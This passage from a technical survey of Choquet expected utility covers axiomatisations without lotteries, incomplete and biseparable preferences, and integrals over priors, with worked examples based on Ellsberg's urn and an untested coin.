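V(f) = (1−ε) ∫ u(f) dp + ε · min { ∫ u(f) dq : q ∈ C* }

for ≿^, where p is a single prior in C* and ε lies between 0 and 1. The 2010 framework is the case ε = 1. Kopylov notes that Ellsberg suggested the same formula in 1961, and that in an experiment of 1964 Becker and Brownson estimated an average weight of 0.768 on the least favourable possibility.

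If C* is the core of a convex capacity w, this person is a CEU maximiser with the capacity (1−ε)p + εw. For Ellsberg's urn, let C* contain every possible composition, let p give each colour probability 1/3, and let ε be 1/2. Each event's capacity is then halfway between its guaranteed share and its share under equal proportions, which is the capacity used in the running example. So a person can value a bet on yellow at 1/6 without claiming to have proved that yellow's share is at least 1/6. An observer who sees only ≿^ cannot tell this person from one who satisfies Caution and has the smaller objective set, in which yellow's probability ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

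A person may also consider several completions. Girlanda assumes that the person has finitely many candidates for ≿^, each consistent with ≿*, and follows any ranking on which all the candidates agree. Under a technical condition on the candidates' values, the final choice maximises a weighted sum of those values. If every candidate is a CEU preference with the same utility, so is the result, and its capacity is the weighted average of theirs. A more pessimistic person uses the lowest weighted sum over a set of possible weights, and the resulting preference may not be CEU. This happens with the investor who uses the lower of two economists' expected utilities, even though each economist alone is an SEU maximiser.

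Giving up transitivity makes it possible to keep independence. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's *justifiable preferences* rank f at least as high as g if at least one prior in a set gives f at least as high an expected utility. This rule completes the unanimity rule and satisfies full independence, but it can violate transitivity. If p(Y) can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, a sure 0.2 is at least as good as a bet on yellow, and the bet is at least as good as a sure 0.4, yet a sure 0.2 is worse than a sure 0.4. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a wider class, in which a person has several sets of priors and f is at least as good as g if all the priors in at least one set agree. They characterise the members of this class that are complete, and those that avoid this kind of inconsistency, in which comparisons with an uncertain act contradict the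 ranking of two constant acts. CEU gives up full independence instead and keeps both completeness and transitivity.

### Two Choquet integrals

Choquet integrals can also represent an incomplete preference. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* starts from a single reflexive and transitive relation ≿ that may leave some acts unranked. Its Theorem 4 uses these axioms:

- Constant acts: ≿ ranks every pair of constant acts, and is strict for at least one pair.
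- Continuity: for all acts f, g, f′ and g′, the set of weights λ in [0, 1] with λf + (1−λ)g ≿ λf′ + (1−λ)g′ is closed.
- Comonotonic independence: if f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic, then f ≿ g exactly when αf + (1−α)h ≿ αg + (1−α)h, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Monotonicity, as in Schmeidler's theorem.
- Comparability: let x and y be constant acts. If ≿ does not rank f and x, or g and y, but x ≻ g and f ≻ y, then f ≻ g.

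They hold exactly when there are a nonconstant utility u and two capacities, a pessimistic v₁ and an optimistic v₂, with ∫ u(f) dv₁ ≤ ∫ u(f) dv₂ for every act f, such that

f ≿ g if and only if ∫ u(f) dv₁ ≥ ∫ u(g) dv₁ and ∫ u(f) dv₂ ≥ ∫ u(g) dv₂.

The utility u is unique up to scale and origin, and given u, both capacities are unique. The capacities need not be convex. The paper's main model uses C-independence instead of comonotonic independence, and also assumes that, for every constant act x, the acts at least as good as x form a convex set, as do the acts at most as good as x. Adding this assumption to Theorem 4 makes v₁ convex and v₂ concave. The integral with respect to v₁ is then the lowest expected utility over one set of priors, and the integral with respect to v₂ is the highest over another.

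This relation is not an objective relation in the 2010 sense, because it can violate independence for acts that hedge each other. In Ellsberg's urn, let v₁ give each event its smallest possible share of the balls and v₂ its largest. A bet with utility 1 on yellow has the values 0 and 2/3, and a bet with utility 0.9 on green has the values 0 and 0.6, so ≿ ranks the first bet higher. The unanimity rule does not rank them, since the urn may contain no yellow balls. If we mix each bet half and half with a bet of utility 1 on green, the first mixture has the value 1/3 under both measures and the second has the values 0 and about 0.63, so ≿ no longer ranks them.

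*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* also studies completions of its main model. If a completion is continuous and monotone and satisfies C-independence, it ranks acts by a fixed weighted average of the pessimistic and optimistic values. The same reasoning applies to the two Choquet integrals. Acts that agree on both values are indifferent under ≿, and so under any completion. C-independence lets us shift and rescale every act whose two values differ until they are 0 and 1, so a single number, the value of such an act, determines the rest of the ranking. For some α between 0 and 1, the completion must therefore rank acts by

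α ∫ u(f) dv₁ + (1−α) ∫ u(f) dv₂,

which is the Choquet integral for the capacity αv₁ + (1−α)v₂. The completion satisfies comonotonic independence even though we assumed only C-independence for it. With the two capacities for Ellsberg's urn and α = ¾, the result is again the running capacity.

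## Deriving the theory without built-in lotteries

In Schmeidler's theorem, the consequences of acts are lotteries with known probabilities, and some economists objected to this. Gilboa thought "objective" probability was too controversial to build into a theory of subjective belief. Wakker (1989), in *Continuous Subjective Expected Utility with Non-Additive Probabilities*, expected the lotteries to look like an "artificial construct" in many economic applications. For example, a farmer who chooses between two crops gets a harvest rather than a lottery.

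Schmeidler's proof uses the lotteries to measure both utility and the capacity, and his main axiom uses them to mix acts. A derivation without lotteries needs another way to measure utility and the capacity, and an axiom to replace his.

### The comonotonic sure-thing principle

In Savage's setting, where acts assign outcomes directly to states, the counterpart of independence is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts agree on an event, changing their common outcomes there does not change how they rank. The usual choices in Ellsberg's example violate this principle. The bets on red and on yellow both pay nothing on green, and raising that payment to €1 in both bets reverses most people's preference.

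Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, restrict the sure-thing principle to cases where the four acts involved are pairwise comonotonic. Like comonotonic independence, the restricted version does not apply to Ellsberg's bets. Every CEU maximiser satisfies it because comonotonic acts share one set of weights. The common part therefore adds the same amount to the value of both acts, before and after it changes.

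The converse fails. Chew and Wakker assume that the preference is complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and that there are at least three disjoint *essential* events, meaning events on which the outcome can make a difference to the person. Under these conditions, the preference satisfies the comonotonic sure-thing principle exactly when the formula

V(f) = Σᵢ [W(xᵢ, A₁∪…∪Aᵢ) − W(xᵢ, A₁∪…∪Aᵢ₋₁)]

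represents it. Here f pays xᵢ on the event Aᵢ, with the payments listed from highest to lowest, and W is a function of an amount and an event together, with W(0, E) = 0. Chew and Wakker call this *cumulative utility*. CEU is the special case W(x, E) = v(E)u(x), in which belief and utility separate.

They need not separate. Suppose a person values the first €100 of any payment with a capacity that gives yellow 1/6, and everything above €100 with a more cautious capacity that gives yellow 1/12. A €100 bet on yellow is worth €16.70 to them, and a €200 bet is worth €16.70 + €8.30 = €25. They value a bet on a roulette wheel at its expected payoff, so a 14% chance of €100 is worth €14 and a 14% chance of €200 is worth €28. They therefore prefer to bet on yellow when the prize is €100 and on the wheel when it is €200. Under CEU, the ranking of two bets with the same prize depends only on the capacities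 of the events, so changing the prize can't reverse it. This person's preferences satisfy the comonotonic sure-thing principle, but no single capacity describes their willingness to bet.

One can also read W(x, E) as v(E) times a utility that varies with the event. Choices reveal only the product, the same difficulty that state-dependent utility causes for SEU. Cumulative prospect theory is another special case, with one capacity for gains and another for losses.

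The proof starts from acts that share a ranking of the states. Among these acts, the restricted principle is the ordinary sure-thing principle. In a theorem published in 1960, Gérard Debreu showed that a preference satisfying this principle has an additive representation, a sum with one term for each state. His theorem covers sets of acts in which the outcome in each state can vary freely, so Wakker had to extend it to acts that share a ranking. The hardest step is to make the sums for different rankings agree on constant acts, which belong to every ranking.

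To get CEU, one needs a further condition that splits W into a capacity and a utility.

### Measuring utility by trade-offs

Wakker assumes finitely many states and a continuum of outcomes, such as amounts of money. This lets him measure utility by trading off an improvement in one state against an improvement in another.

Take the untested coin with v(heads) = v(tails) = 0.4, and suppose that the utility of €x is √x. An observer knows neither of these facts. Write (x, y) for the act that pays €x on heads and €y on tails. The observer finds two indifferences:

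(36, 0) ∼ (9, 4)

(81, 0) ∼ (36, 4)

All four acts pay more on heads than on tails. Under CEU they therefore share one set of weights, p for heads and 1 − p for tails, and the indifferences become

p·u(36) + (1−p)·u(0) = p·u(9) + (1−p)·u(4)

p·u(81) + (1−p)·u(0) = p·u(36) + (1−p)·u(4).

Rearranging both gives

p·[u(36) − u(9)] = (1−p)·[u(4) − u(0)] = p·[u(81) − u(36)].

If p is positive, it cancels, so u(36) − u(9) = u(81) − u(36). The observer has learned, without knowing p, that going from €9 to €36 improves utility by as much as going from €36 to €81.

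Further indifferences of the same kind extend the sequence to €144, €225 and €324, in equal steps of utility. This person is also indifferent between (324, 9) and a sure €81, which determines the capacity. There are five steps from €9 to €324 and two from €9 to €81, so the weight on heads is v(heads) = 2/5.

The method breaks down if the ranking changes. Suppose the observer starts from €0 on heads instead of €9. The person treats the two sides of the coin alike, so (4, 0) ∼ (0, 4). Reasoning as before, the observer would conclude that u(4) − u(0) equals u(36) − u(9). But the first difference is 2 and the second is 3. In (0, 4) tails pays more, so heads has a weight of 0.6 there and only 0.4 in (4, 0). Written out, the indifference is

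0.4·u(4) + 0.6·u(0) = 0.6·u(0) + 0.4·u(4),

which is true of every utility function and so gives the observer no information about u.

Wakker's axiom requires the valid measurements to agree with one another. Write fᵢα for the act f with its outcome in state i replaced by α. *Comonotonic cardinal coordinate independence* is the condition that

if fᵢα ≾ gᵢβ, fᵢγ ≿ gᵢδ and f′ⱼα ≿ g′ⱼβ, then f′ⱼγ ≿ g′ⱼδ.

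The four acts built from f and g must share a ranking of the states, and state i must matter under that ranking. The four built from f′ and g′ must also share a ranking, which can be different. The first two preferences imply that u(α) − u(β) is at most u(γ) − u(δ). So if getting α instead of β in state j is enough to make the first act at least as good as the second, getting γ instead of δ there must also be enough.

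For example, the person with the coin is indifferent between (81, 36) and (182.25, 9). The measurement on heads showed that going from €9 to €36 adds as much utility as going from €36 to €81. Replacing €9 with €36 and €36 with €81 on tails must therefore preserve the indifference, so a sure €81 must be as good as (182.25, 36). Both have a utility of 9.

Wakker proves that a preference has a CEU representation with continuous utility exactly when it is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies this axiom. Monotonicity follows from these axioms. If at least two states matter under some ranking, the capacity is unique and utility is unique up to scale and origin. This condition fails for someone who judges every act by its worst outcome. Only one state then matters under each ranking, so there are no tradeoffs between states, and any increasing transformation of utility represents the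 same preference.

Wakker admits that his axiom is less simple and appealing than comonotonic independence. But anyone who accepts Schmeidler's axioms must also accept his. To see why, suppose that a person violates it with strict preferences: fᵢα ≺ gᵢβ, fᵢγ ≻ gᵢδ and f′ⱼα ≻ g′ⱼβ, but f′ⱼγ ≺ g′ⱼδ.

1. By comonotonic independence, mixing fᵢα half and half with gᵢδ is worse than mixing gᵢβ with gᵢδ, which in turn is worse than mixing gᵢβ with fᵢγ.
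2. The first and last of these mixtures differ only in state i, where they give ½α + ½δ and ½β + ½γ. By monotonicity, ½β + ½γ must be the better lottery.
3. The same argument with f′ and g′ makes ½α + ½δ the better lottery, which is a contradiction.

### Rich events instead of rich outcomes

Trade-offs require outcomes that vary continuously, which is a problem if the outcomes are, say, three job offers. Gilboa works in Savage's setting and allows any set of outcomes, as long as the person strictly ranks at least three of them. He requires finely divisible events instead.

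His replacement for the sure-thing principle, P2\*, compares the importance of events. The comparison starts with two equally good acts, one giving outcome x throughout event A and the other giving x throughout event B. If replacing x with a better outcome y in both leaves the first act at least as good as the second, the improvement matters at least as much on A as on B. P2\* requires the same conclusion for any other pair of acts and any other improvement, provided that the acts improved on A, both before and after the improvement, are all comonotonic with one another, and so are the acts improved on B.

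Ellsberg's urn shows why the proviso is needed. With the running capacity, if the other colours give 0, raising the utility on yellow from 0 to 1 adds 1/6 and raising it on red adds 1/3, so red matters more. If green already gives 1, raising yellow adds v(Y∪G) − v(G) = 1/2, while raising red still adds 1/3, so yellow matters more. P2\* allows this reversal because the acts involved include a bet on yellow and a bet on green, which aren't comonotonic.

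P2\* also implies that the choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize, which Savage assumed as a separate axiom. This requirement excludes the person who is more cautious about amounts above €100, and so separates belief from utility.

Gilboa also had to change several of Savage's other axioms. Savage needs only two outcomes that the person ranks strictly, but Gilboa needs three, because with two outcomes CEU ranks bets by the capacity of the winning event, and any increasing transformation of the capacity gives the same ranking. Savage also assumes that a better outcome on an event makes an act strictly better unless the event never matters. Under a capacity, an event can have positive weight on its own but add nothing to another event, so Gilboa requires only that the act be no worse. Two technical axioms replace Savage's assumption that events can be divided finely. The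 first makes it possible to reach indifference by giving the better outcome on only part of an event, and the second rules out an endless series of equally valuable improvements between fixed limits. A last axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

These axioms hold exactly when a bounded utility and a capacity with *convex range* represent the preference. Convex range means that between any two nested events there are events with every intermediate capacity. This requires infinitely many states, so the three colours of Ellsberg's urn are not enough. One could add detail to the states, such as the exact point at which a wheel stops.

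Wakker measures utility first and then the capacity. Gilboa must do the reverse, because his outcomes may be too few to form a scale. He takes three outcomes, with utilities 1, a and 0, and looks for an event A₁ such that getting the best outcome on A₁ and the worst elsewhere is as good as getting the middle outcome for sure. Then v(A₁) = a. He then finds an event A₂ inside A₁ such that the best outcome on A₂ is as good as the middle outcome on A₁, with the worst outcome elsewhere in both cases, so v(A₂) = a². Repeating this step gives events with capacities a³, a⁴ and so on, which serve as smaller and smaller units.

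To count how many units an event contains, Gilboa must be able to tell from choices when v(B) = v(B₁) + v(B₂). He cannot just combine disjoint events, since v need not be additive. He uses the middle outcome as a counterweight:

- Suppose that upgrading the middle outcome to the best on B₁ is exactly as good as enlarging the event on which the person gets at least the middle outcome from F to F′. Then (1−a)·v(B₁) = a·[v(F′) − v(F)].
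- Suppose also that having the best outcome on B with at least the middle outcome on F is as good as having the best on B₂ with at least the middle on F′. Then (1−a)·[v(B) − v(B₂)] = a·[v(F′) − v(F)].

Together these give v(B) − v(B₂) = v(B₁). Once the capacity is known, it determines the utility of any outcome x between the best and the worst. Find an event E such that the decision maker is indifferent between getting x for sure and a bet that pays the best outcome if E occurs and the worst outcome otherwise. The utility of x is then v(E). This method measures utility using events, whereas Schmeidler's theorem uses known probabilities.

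### A wheel among the states

Gilboa's proof is long because nothing in his setting has a known probability. Sarin and Wakker (1992), in *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility*, keep the roulette wheel but treat its results as events, so a state might record both the colour of the ball and the number on the wheel. Acts assign outcomes rather than lotteries to these states. For acts that depend only on unambiguous events, such as those on the wheel, they assume Savage's axioms, including the full sure-thing principle. This gives expected utility for these acts, with an additive probability and a utility.

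Their main axiom, *cumulative dominance*, extends the theory to all other acts. It requires f ≿ g whenever, for every outcome x, the person finds a bet on "f gives x or better" at least as good as a bet on "g gives x or better".

For each event there is an unambiguous event that the person finds equally good to bet on, and the probability of that unambiguous event is the capacity of the original one. For example, an act might have utility 50 on red, 100 on yellow and 0 on green. Its utility is at least 100 on Y, which matches a 1/6 chance on the wheel, and at least 50 on R∪Y, which matches a 1/2 chance. An act on the wheel with a 1/6 chance of 100, a 1/3 chance of 50 and a 1/2 chance of 0 reaches each of these levels on an event that is equally good to bet on. Cumulative dominance, applied in both directions, therefore implies that the person is indifferent between the two acts. The wheel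 act has an expected utility of 33.3, which is the Choquet integral of the original act.

In *A General Theory for Quantifying Beliefs*, Sarin and Wakker (1992) require the sure-thing principle only for unambiguous acts with two outcomes. Matching and cumulative dominance still give a unique capacity, and each act is still as good as a wheel act with the matching chances. But the person may rank wheel acts by any continuous rule that prefers higher chances of better outcomes. CEU is the case where that rule is expected utility.

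The capacity depends on which events one treats as unambiguous. Sarin and Wakker warn that more than one family of events may satisfy their axioms and that different families can give different capacities. Suppose there are two wheels, and a person finds a chance p on the second only as good as a chance p² on the first. Half of the second wheel then has a capacity of 1/4 when measured by the first, while half of the first has a capacity of about 0.71 when measured by the second. The general theory doesn't determine which wheel is the right standard. If expected utility holds on the first wheel, it fails on the second, so the axioms for CEU select the first.

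Moving the wheel into the states also changes what the theory implies about hedging. In Schmeidler's setting, the half-and-half mixture of a bet on yellow and a bet on green must be worth 1/3. With the wheel among the states, the same arrangement is a bet on the event "an odd number and a yellow ball, or an even number and a green ball". The axioms do not determine this event's capacity from the capacities of the colours. The person may value the bet at 1/3, or at 1/6, the value of each bet alone. So one can accept CEU in this form without accepting that a random device removes ambiguity.

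### When the full sure-thing principle holds

Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, proves that a CEU maximiser who satisfies the sure-thing principle for all acts has an additive capacity if either of two richness conditions holds. Either the range of utility contains an interval and at least three disjoint events matter, or the capacity has convex range. Together, these conditions cover the theorems of Schmeidler, Gilboa and Wakker. They also cover Sarin and Wakker's theorem if there are enough unambiguous events to divide any other event finely.

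With money outcomes and finitely many states, the proof compares two additive formulas for the same preference. Given the full sure-thing principle, Debreu's theorem provides a single sum V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) that ranks all acts. For acts whose outcomes put the states in the same order, CEU provides another sum, in which each state contributes its weight times the utility of its outcome. Two such formulas can differ only in scale and origin, so each Vᵢ is a fixed multiple of u plus a constant. Since the functions Vᵢ don't depend on the order of the states, the weights can't either, and v is additive.

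Three events are necessary because the sure-thing principle rules out almost nothing when there are only two states. If two acts agree on tails, the one with the better outcome on heads is better, whatever outcome they share on tails. The person who gives each side of the untested coin a capacity of 0.4 therefore satisfies the principle but does not maximise expected utility.

Even with more states, the result needs one of the richness conditions. Wakker gives an example with five states and only two outcomes, adapted from a 1959 paper by Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg on qualitative probability. The capacity assigns the 32 events the values 0, 1/31, 2/31 and so on up to 1, and the preference satisfies the sure-thing principle. Four of the comparisons are:

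| Less likely event | Capacity | More likely event | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 5/31 | {4} | 6/31 |
| {1, 4} | 7/31 | {2, 3} | 8/31 |
| {3, 4} | 12/31 | {1, 5} | 13/31 |
| {2, 5} | 15/31 | {1, 3, 4} | 16/31 |

States 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice among the less likely events and twice among the more likely ones, and states 2 and 5 each appear once in each group. Under an additive probability, the probabilities in the two groups would therefore have the same sum. But each more likely event must also have a higher probability than the less likely event it is paired with, which would make the sums unequal, so no additive probability is possible.

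Wakker argues from these choices that continuity axioms are less harmless than economists often assume. A researcher who collected the choices would find no violation of the sure-thing principle or of Savage's other intuitive axioms, and might conclude that the person maximises expected utility. But no extension of the data to a richer set of acts can satisfy both the intuitive axioms and continuity.

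### Separating attitudes to chance and to ambiguity

Like Schmeidler's theorem, Sarin and Wakker's derivation of CEU requires expected utility for bets with known probabilities, where people often violate it. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, remove this requirement. Their formula is

V(f) = ∫ u(f) d(g∘v),

the Choquet integral for the capacity that gives each event E the value g(v(E)). The capacity v agrees with the known probabilities wherever there are any, and g is a function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that describes how the person distorts chances. For acts with known probabilities, the formula reduces to rank-dependent expected utility. If g(p) = p, it is CEU with expected utility for known chances. Amos Tversky and Craig Fox introduced this form in 1995 without axioms.

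Acts are bounded functions from states to amounts of money. Some of the events form a *source*, on which a probability P is given. The source is atomless, so one can divide its events into parts of any smaller probability. Preferences satisfy six axioms in addition to completeness and transitivity.

- Risk conformity: two acts that depend only on the source and have the same distribution under P are indifferent.
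- Monotonicity: an act that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good.
- Strict risk monotonicity: for acts on the source, paying at least as much with probability one, and more with positive probability, is strictly better.
- Continuity: if a bounded sequence of acts converges state by state and every act in it is at least as good as f, so is the limit. The same holds for "at most as good".
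- Risk symmetry: swapping the two middle amounts in a certain two-stage coin flip makes no difference.
- Subjective comonotonic independence: if two acts are indifferent and both are comonotonic with a third and with each other, averaging each with the third act in terms of utility keeps them indifferent.

The first four axioms guarantee that every event E has a unique *matching probability*, which is the capacity v(E). The decision maker is indifferent between winning a prize with this known probability and winning the same prize if E occurs.

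The last two axioms need a way to average outcomes without lotteries. Take a fair coin from the source, and write c(x, y) for the sure amount that is as good as getting x on heads and y on tails. Risk symmetry concerns amounts z and z′ between x and y, with x the largest. Getting c(x, z) on heads and c(z′, y) on tails must be as good as getting c(x, z′) on heads and c(z, y) on tails. The *subjective midpoint* of x and y is the amount z for which getting x on heads and y on tails is as good as getting c(x, z) on heads and c(z, y) on tails. If w = g(½) is the weight on the better side of the coin, this means

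w·u(x) + (1−w)·u(y) = w²·u(x) + 2w(1−w)·u(z) + (1−w)²·u(y),

and solving for u(z) gives ½u(x) + ½u(y), whatever w is. For someone whose utility is √x and who gives the better side a weight of 0.4, the midpoint of €9 and €81 is €36. A coin flip between €81 and €9 is worth €29.16 to this person. So is one between €51.84 and €17.64, which are the sure equivalents of the flips between €81 and €36 and between €36 and €9. The result agrees with the trade-off method, which also placed €36 halfway between €9 and €81.

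Taking the midpoint of two acts' outcomes in each state gives the equivalent of a half-and-half mixture of the acts. Subjective comonotonic independence is Schmeidler's axiom applied to these mixtures.

Van Oosten and Wang prove that the axioms hold exactly when the formula represents the preference, with u and g continuous and strictly increasing and v a continuous capacity that equals P on the source. Utility is unique up to scale and origin, and g and v are unique. The philosopher Lara Buchak also axiomatised the model in 2025. She does not take the probability as given, but she assumes that matching probabilities exist, which Van Oosten and Wang prove.

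Every preference of this kind is also a Choquet preference for the capacity g∘v, so dropping the requirement of expected utility for known chances allows no new rankings of acts. The source adds a way to split that capacity into v and g. A person might value a bet on either colour of a two-colour urn at 1/4. If they dislike chance in general, v is 1/2 for each colour and g(1/2) = 1/4. If they dislike only ambiguity, v is 1/4 for each colour and g(p) = p. Of two people who satisfy the axioms, the second is more ambiguity averse exactly when the second's matching probability is no higher than the first's for any event. The two need not have the same utility or the same g.

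The split also weakens the link between diversification and ambiguity aversion. A person *seeks diversification* if averaging the payments of two equally good acts never makes them worse off, which holds exactly when u is concave and g∘v is convex. In CEU with expected utility for known chances, this implies ambiguity aversion, but Van Oosten and Wang show that it does not in their model. In a preference built by their method, g(p) = p² and each side of an untested coin has a matching probability of about 0.71, so the person would much rather bet on this coin than on a tested one. Their dislike of known chances offsets this liking for ambiguity, so g∘v gives each side only ½ and is convex, and they still seek diversification.

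The split requires an externally given probability, which Gilboa wanted to avoid. That probability is now a property of particular events instead of a feature of the consequences.

| Derivation | Setting | In place of comonotonic independence | What has to be rich | How u and v are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmeidler | States with lotteries as consequences | (the axiom itself) | Lotteries | u from lotteries, then v from known chances |
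| Gilboa | Savage's | P2\* | Events (v has convex range) | v from ever smaller unit events, then u from bets |
| Wakker | Finitely many states | Comonotonic cardinal coordinate independence | Outcomes | u from trade-offs, then v from sure equivalents |
| Sarin and Wakker | Savage's, with unambiguous events | Cumulative dominance | Unambiguous events | u from unambiguous acts, v by matching events |
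| Chew and Wakker | Any states, money outcomes | Comonotonic sure-thing principle | Outcomes, and three essential events | Only W(x, E), which need not separate |
| Van Oosten and Wang | Savage's, with a given source | Subjective comonotonic independence, with risk symmetry | The source and money outcomes | v by matching, u from midpoints, g from bets on the source |

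## Weaker and alternative axioms

Most derivations without lotteries change the setting but arrive at the same formula, which evaluates every act with a single capacity. Axioms much weaker than comonotonic independence still give a capacity for bets on events, but comonotonic independence is needed to extend that capacity to acts with three or more utility levels.

### A capacity for bets only

Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, look for the weakest model that still gives a person one utility function and one capacity. They work in Savage's setting. A preference is *biseparable* if a monotone formula V represents it and, for every event E and all outcomes x and y with x at least as good as y,

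V(x if E, y otherwise) = v(E)·u(x) + (1−v(E))·u(y),

where u(x) is the value of getting x for sure. If a bet on at least one event is strictly better than its worse outcome and strictly worse than its better one, V must also be unique up to scale and origin, which makes v unique. For acts with more than two outcomes, the only restriction is monotonicity.

SEU, CEU, maxmin expected utility and rank-dependent expected utility are all biseparable. Cumulative prospect theory is not, because it allows one capacity for gains and another for losses. The only significant restriction among the axioms that characterise biseparable preferences is a weak form of independence, which applies to certain pairs of two-outcome acts.

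Bets may reveal little about how a person values other acts. Suppose someone values a bet on any one of three horses at 1/3 and a bet on any two at 2/3. This capacity is additive, so the person looks like an expected utility maximiser. But when all three horses yield different utilities, they take the average and deduct

(best − middle)·(middle − worst) / [3·(best − worst)].

The deduction is zero when two of the utilities are equal, so it does not change the value of any bet. It is also small enough that raising a utility never makes an act worse. An act with utilities (100, 50, 0) is worth 41.7 to this person instead of 50. Ghirardato and Marinacci point out that a biseparable preference with an additive v need not be SEU.

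Separating u from v is still useful for comparing people. If two people have the same capacity, any difference in how they bet must come from their utilities. One of them is then more risk averse, in a sense defined only in terms of bets, exactly when that person's utility is a concave transformation of the other's.

### Keeping certainty independence

In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, C-independence makes a preference biseparable, because the earlier argument for two states works for any event. Preferences that satisfy C-independence, weak order, continuity, monotonicity and nondegeneracy are called *invariant biseparable*. They include CEU preferences, maxmin expected utility preferences, and those of the person with the three horses, whose deduction grows in proportion to the utilities and does not change when we add a constant to all of them.

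Amarante, in *(Choquet-) Integrating over Priors*, lists the familiar models in this class and the single extra axiom that selects each one. Each axiom concerns a half-and-half mixture of two acts f and g with f ∼ g.

| Model | Pairs of acts with f ∼ g | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SEU | All | ½f + ½g ∼ g |
| CEU | Comonotonic | ½f + ½g ∼ g |
| Maxmin expected utility | All | ½f + ½g ≿ g |

The second axiom implies CEU by the same steps as the earlier argument about uncertainty aversion. Adding a constant to one of two comonotonic profiles makes them equally good and keeps them comonotonic, so the axiom applies. Subtracting the constant then yields comonotonic additivity, and Schmeidler's 1986 theorem gives the Choquet integral.

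The preferences of the person with the three horses satisfy none of these extra axioms. Acts with utilities (100, 100, 0) and (133.3, 33.3, 33.3) are comonotonic, and the person values each at 66.7 but values their equal mixture, (116.7, 66.7, 16.7), at only 58.3.

Given the other axioms, comonotonic independence is equivalent to C-independence plus the requirement that a mixture of two equally good comonotonic acts be as good as either act. The investor who uses the lower of two economists' expected utilities satisfies C-independence but violates the second requirement.

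### A Choquet integral over priors

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci show that someone with an invariant biseparable preference values each act somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility over a set of priors. Amarante proves that this value is always a Choquet integral over priors instead of states. For some capacity W on sets of priors, the value of every act f is the Choquet integral under W of the function that assigns to each prior p the expected utility ∫ u(f) dp. Conversely, every capacity on a set of priors gives an invariant biseparable preference.

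If W is additive, the person averages the priors into one, and the result is SEU. If W assigns 0 to every proper subset of the priors, the result is maxmin expected utility. In the investor example, acts f and g rank the states in the same way, but their expected utilities move in opposite directions as the prior changes, so comonotonic additivity over priors does not apply to them.

C-independence suffices here because expected utility is linear in the prior. If two linear functions on a convex set of priors are comonotonic and neither is constant, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Comonotonic additivity over priors then requires only homogeneity and translation by constants, which C-independence provides. The remaining difficulty is to define W. The capacity of a set of priors should be the value the functional assigns to the function that equals 1 on the set and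 0 elsewhere, but in general no act has that function as its expected utility. Amarante extends the functional to all bounded functions on the priors, keeping it monotone and comonotonically additive, and then applies Schmeidler's theorem.

For the same reason, a person's choices do not determine W. The investor's priors form a line segment from one economist's prior to the other's, and the expected utility of any act is linear along it. Two numbers therefore determine the whole preference, namely the weight on the highest expected utility when it lies at the first end and the weight when it lies at the second. Many capacities W give the same two numbers. Amarante's theorem represents all these preferences in one form, but W does not measure willingness to bet as Schmeidler's unique capacity does.

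The theorem also gives a test for CEU. For each event E, let v(E) be the Choquet integral under W of the probabilities that the priors assign to E. The preference is CEU exactly when, for every act, the Choquet integral over states under v equals the one over priors under W. For the investor's act f, the integral under v is 10 and the integral under W is 20, so the investor's preference is not CEU.

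### Independence for acts that hedge each other

Restricting independence to *anticomonotonic* acts, meaning pairs of acts that never rank two states in the same strict order, still gives SEU. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* reports that its authors had expected the restriction to give another axiomatisation of CEU.

The earlier proof of this result derived comonotonic additivity and then used Schmeidler's theorem. With finitely many states, the theorem is not needed, because the two kinds of additivity together imply additivity for every pair of profiles. For any ordering of the states, each profile is the sum of one that never falls along the order and one that never rises. For example, (0, 6, 4) is (0, 6, 6) plus (0, 0, −2). When two profiles are added, comonotonic additivity applies to the sum of their rising parts and to the sum of their falling parts. These two sums are anticomonotonic,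 so anticomonotonic additivity applies when they are added together.

The paper finds the same collapse in two related arguments. Bruno de Finetti derived subjective probabilities from the requirement that no combination of acceptable bets lead to a sure loss. In finance, a similar argument shows that if traders cannot make a riskless profit, market prices are expected values under some probability. In both cases, imposing the requirement only on anticomonotonic bets or assets is enough to derive the probability.

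Restricting uncertainty aversion to anticomonotonic acts can weaken it. Aouani, Chateauneuf and Ventura characterised the restricted axiom for a CEU maximiser in 2021, assuming monetary outcomes and linear utility, and *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* extends their result to lotteries. The restricted axiom holds exactly when the convexity inequality holds for all events E and F that are disjoint or together cover every state. With three states, all other pairs are nested and satisfy the inequality automatically, so the restricted axiom is as strong as Schmeidler's, but with four states it can be weaker.

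Suppose the capacity is 0.4 for {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, 0.5 for {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for every other event except S. Bets on {1, 2} and {2, 3} are worth 0.4 each. Their half-and-half mixture has utility 1 in state 2, ½ in states 1 and 3, and 0 in state 4, so it is worth ½·0 + ½·0.5 = 0.25. This violates Schmeidler's axiom. The restricted axiom does not apply, because both bets win in state 2 and lose in state 4.

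The paper calls such preferences *double-cautious*. No event other than S has a capacity above ½, and an event has a positive capacity only if its complement has capacity zero, so it would be odd to say that this person likes uncertainty. Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition also classifies them as ambiguity averse, because the core of their capacity is nonempty: it contains the probability that makes state 2 certain.

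### Conditions on the best and worst results

Hartmann and Baccelli (2025), in *Obvious representations*, begin with an axiom weaker than monotonicity. *Obvious dominance* requires every act to be at least as good as its worst result and at most as good as its best. Together with weak order, continuity, nondegeneracy and independence for lotteries, it gives

V(f) = θ(f)·max u(f) + (1−θ(f))·min u(f)

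for some number θ(f) between 0 and 1. To measure θ(f), we look for a lottery between the best and worst results of f that the person finds exactly as good as f. The chance of the best result in that lottery is θ(f). For a bet on E, it is the capacity v(E).

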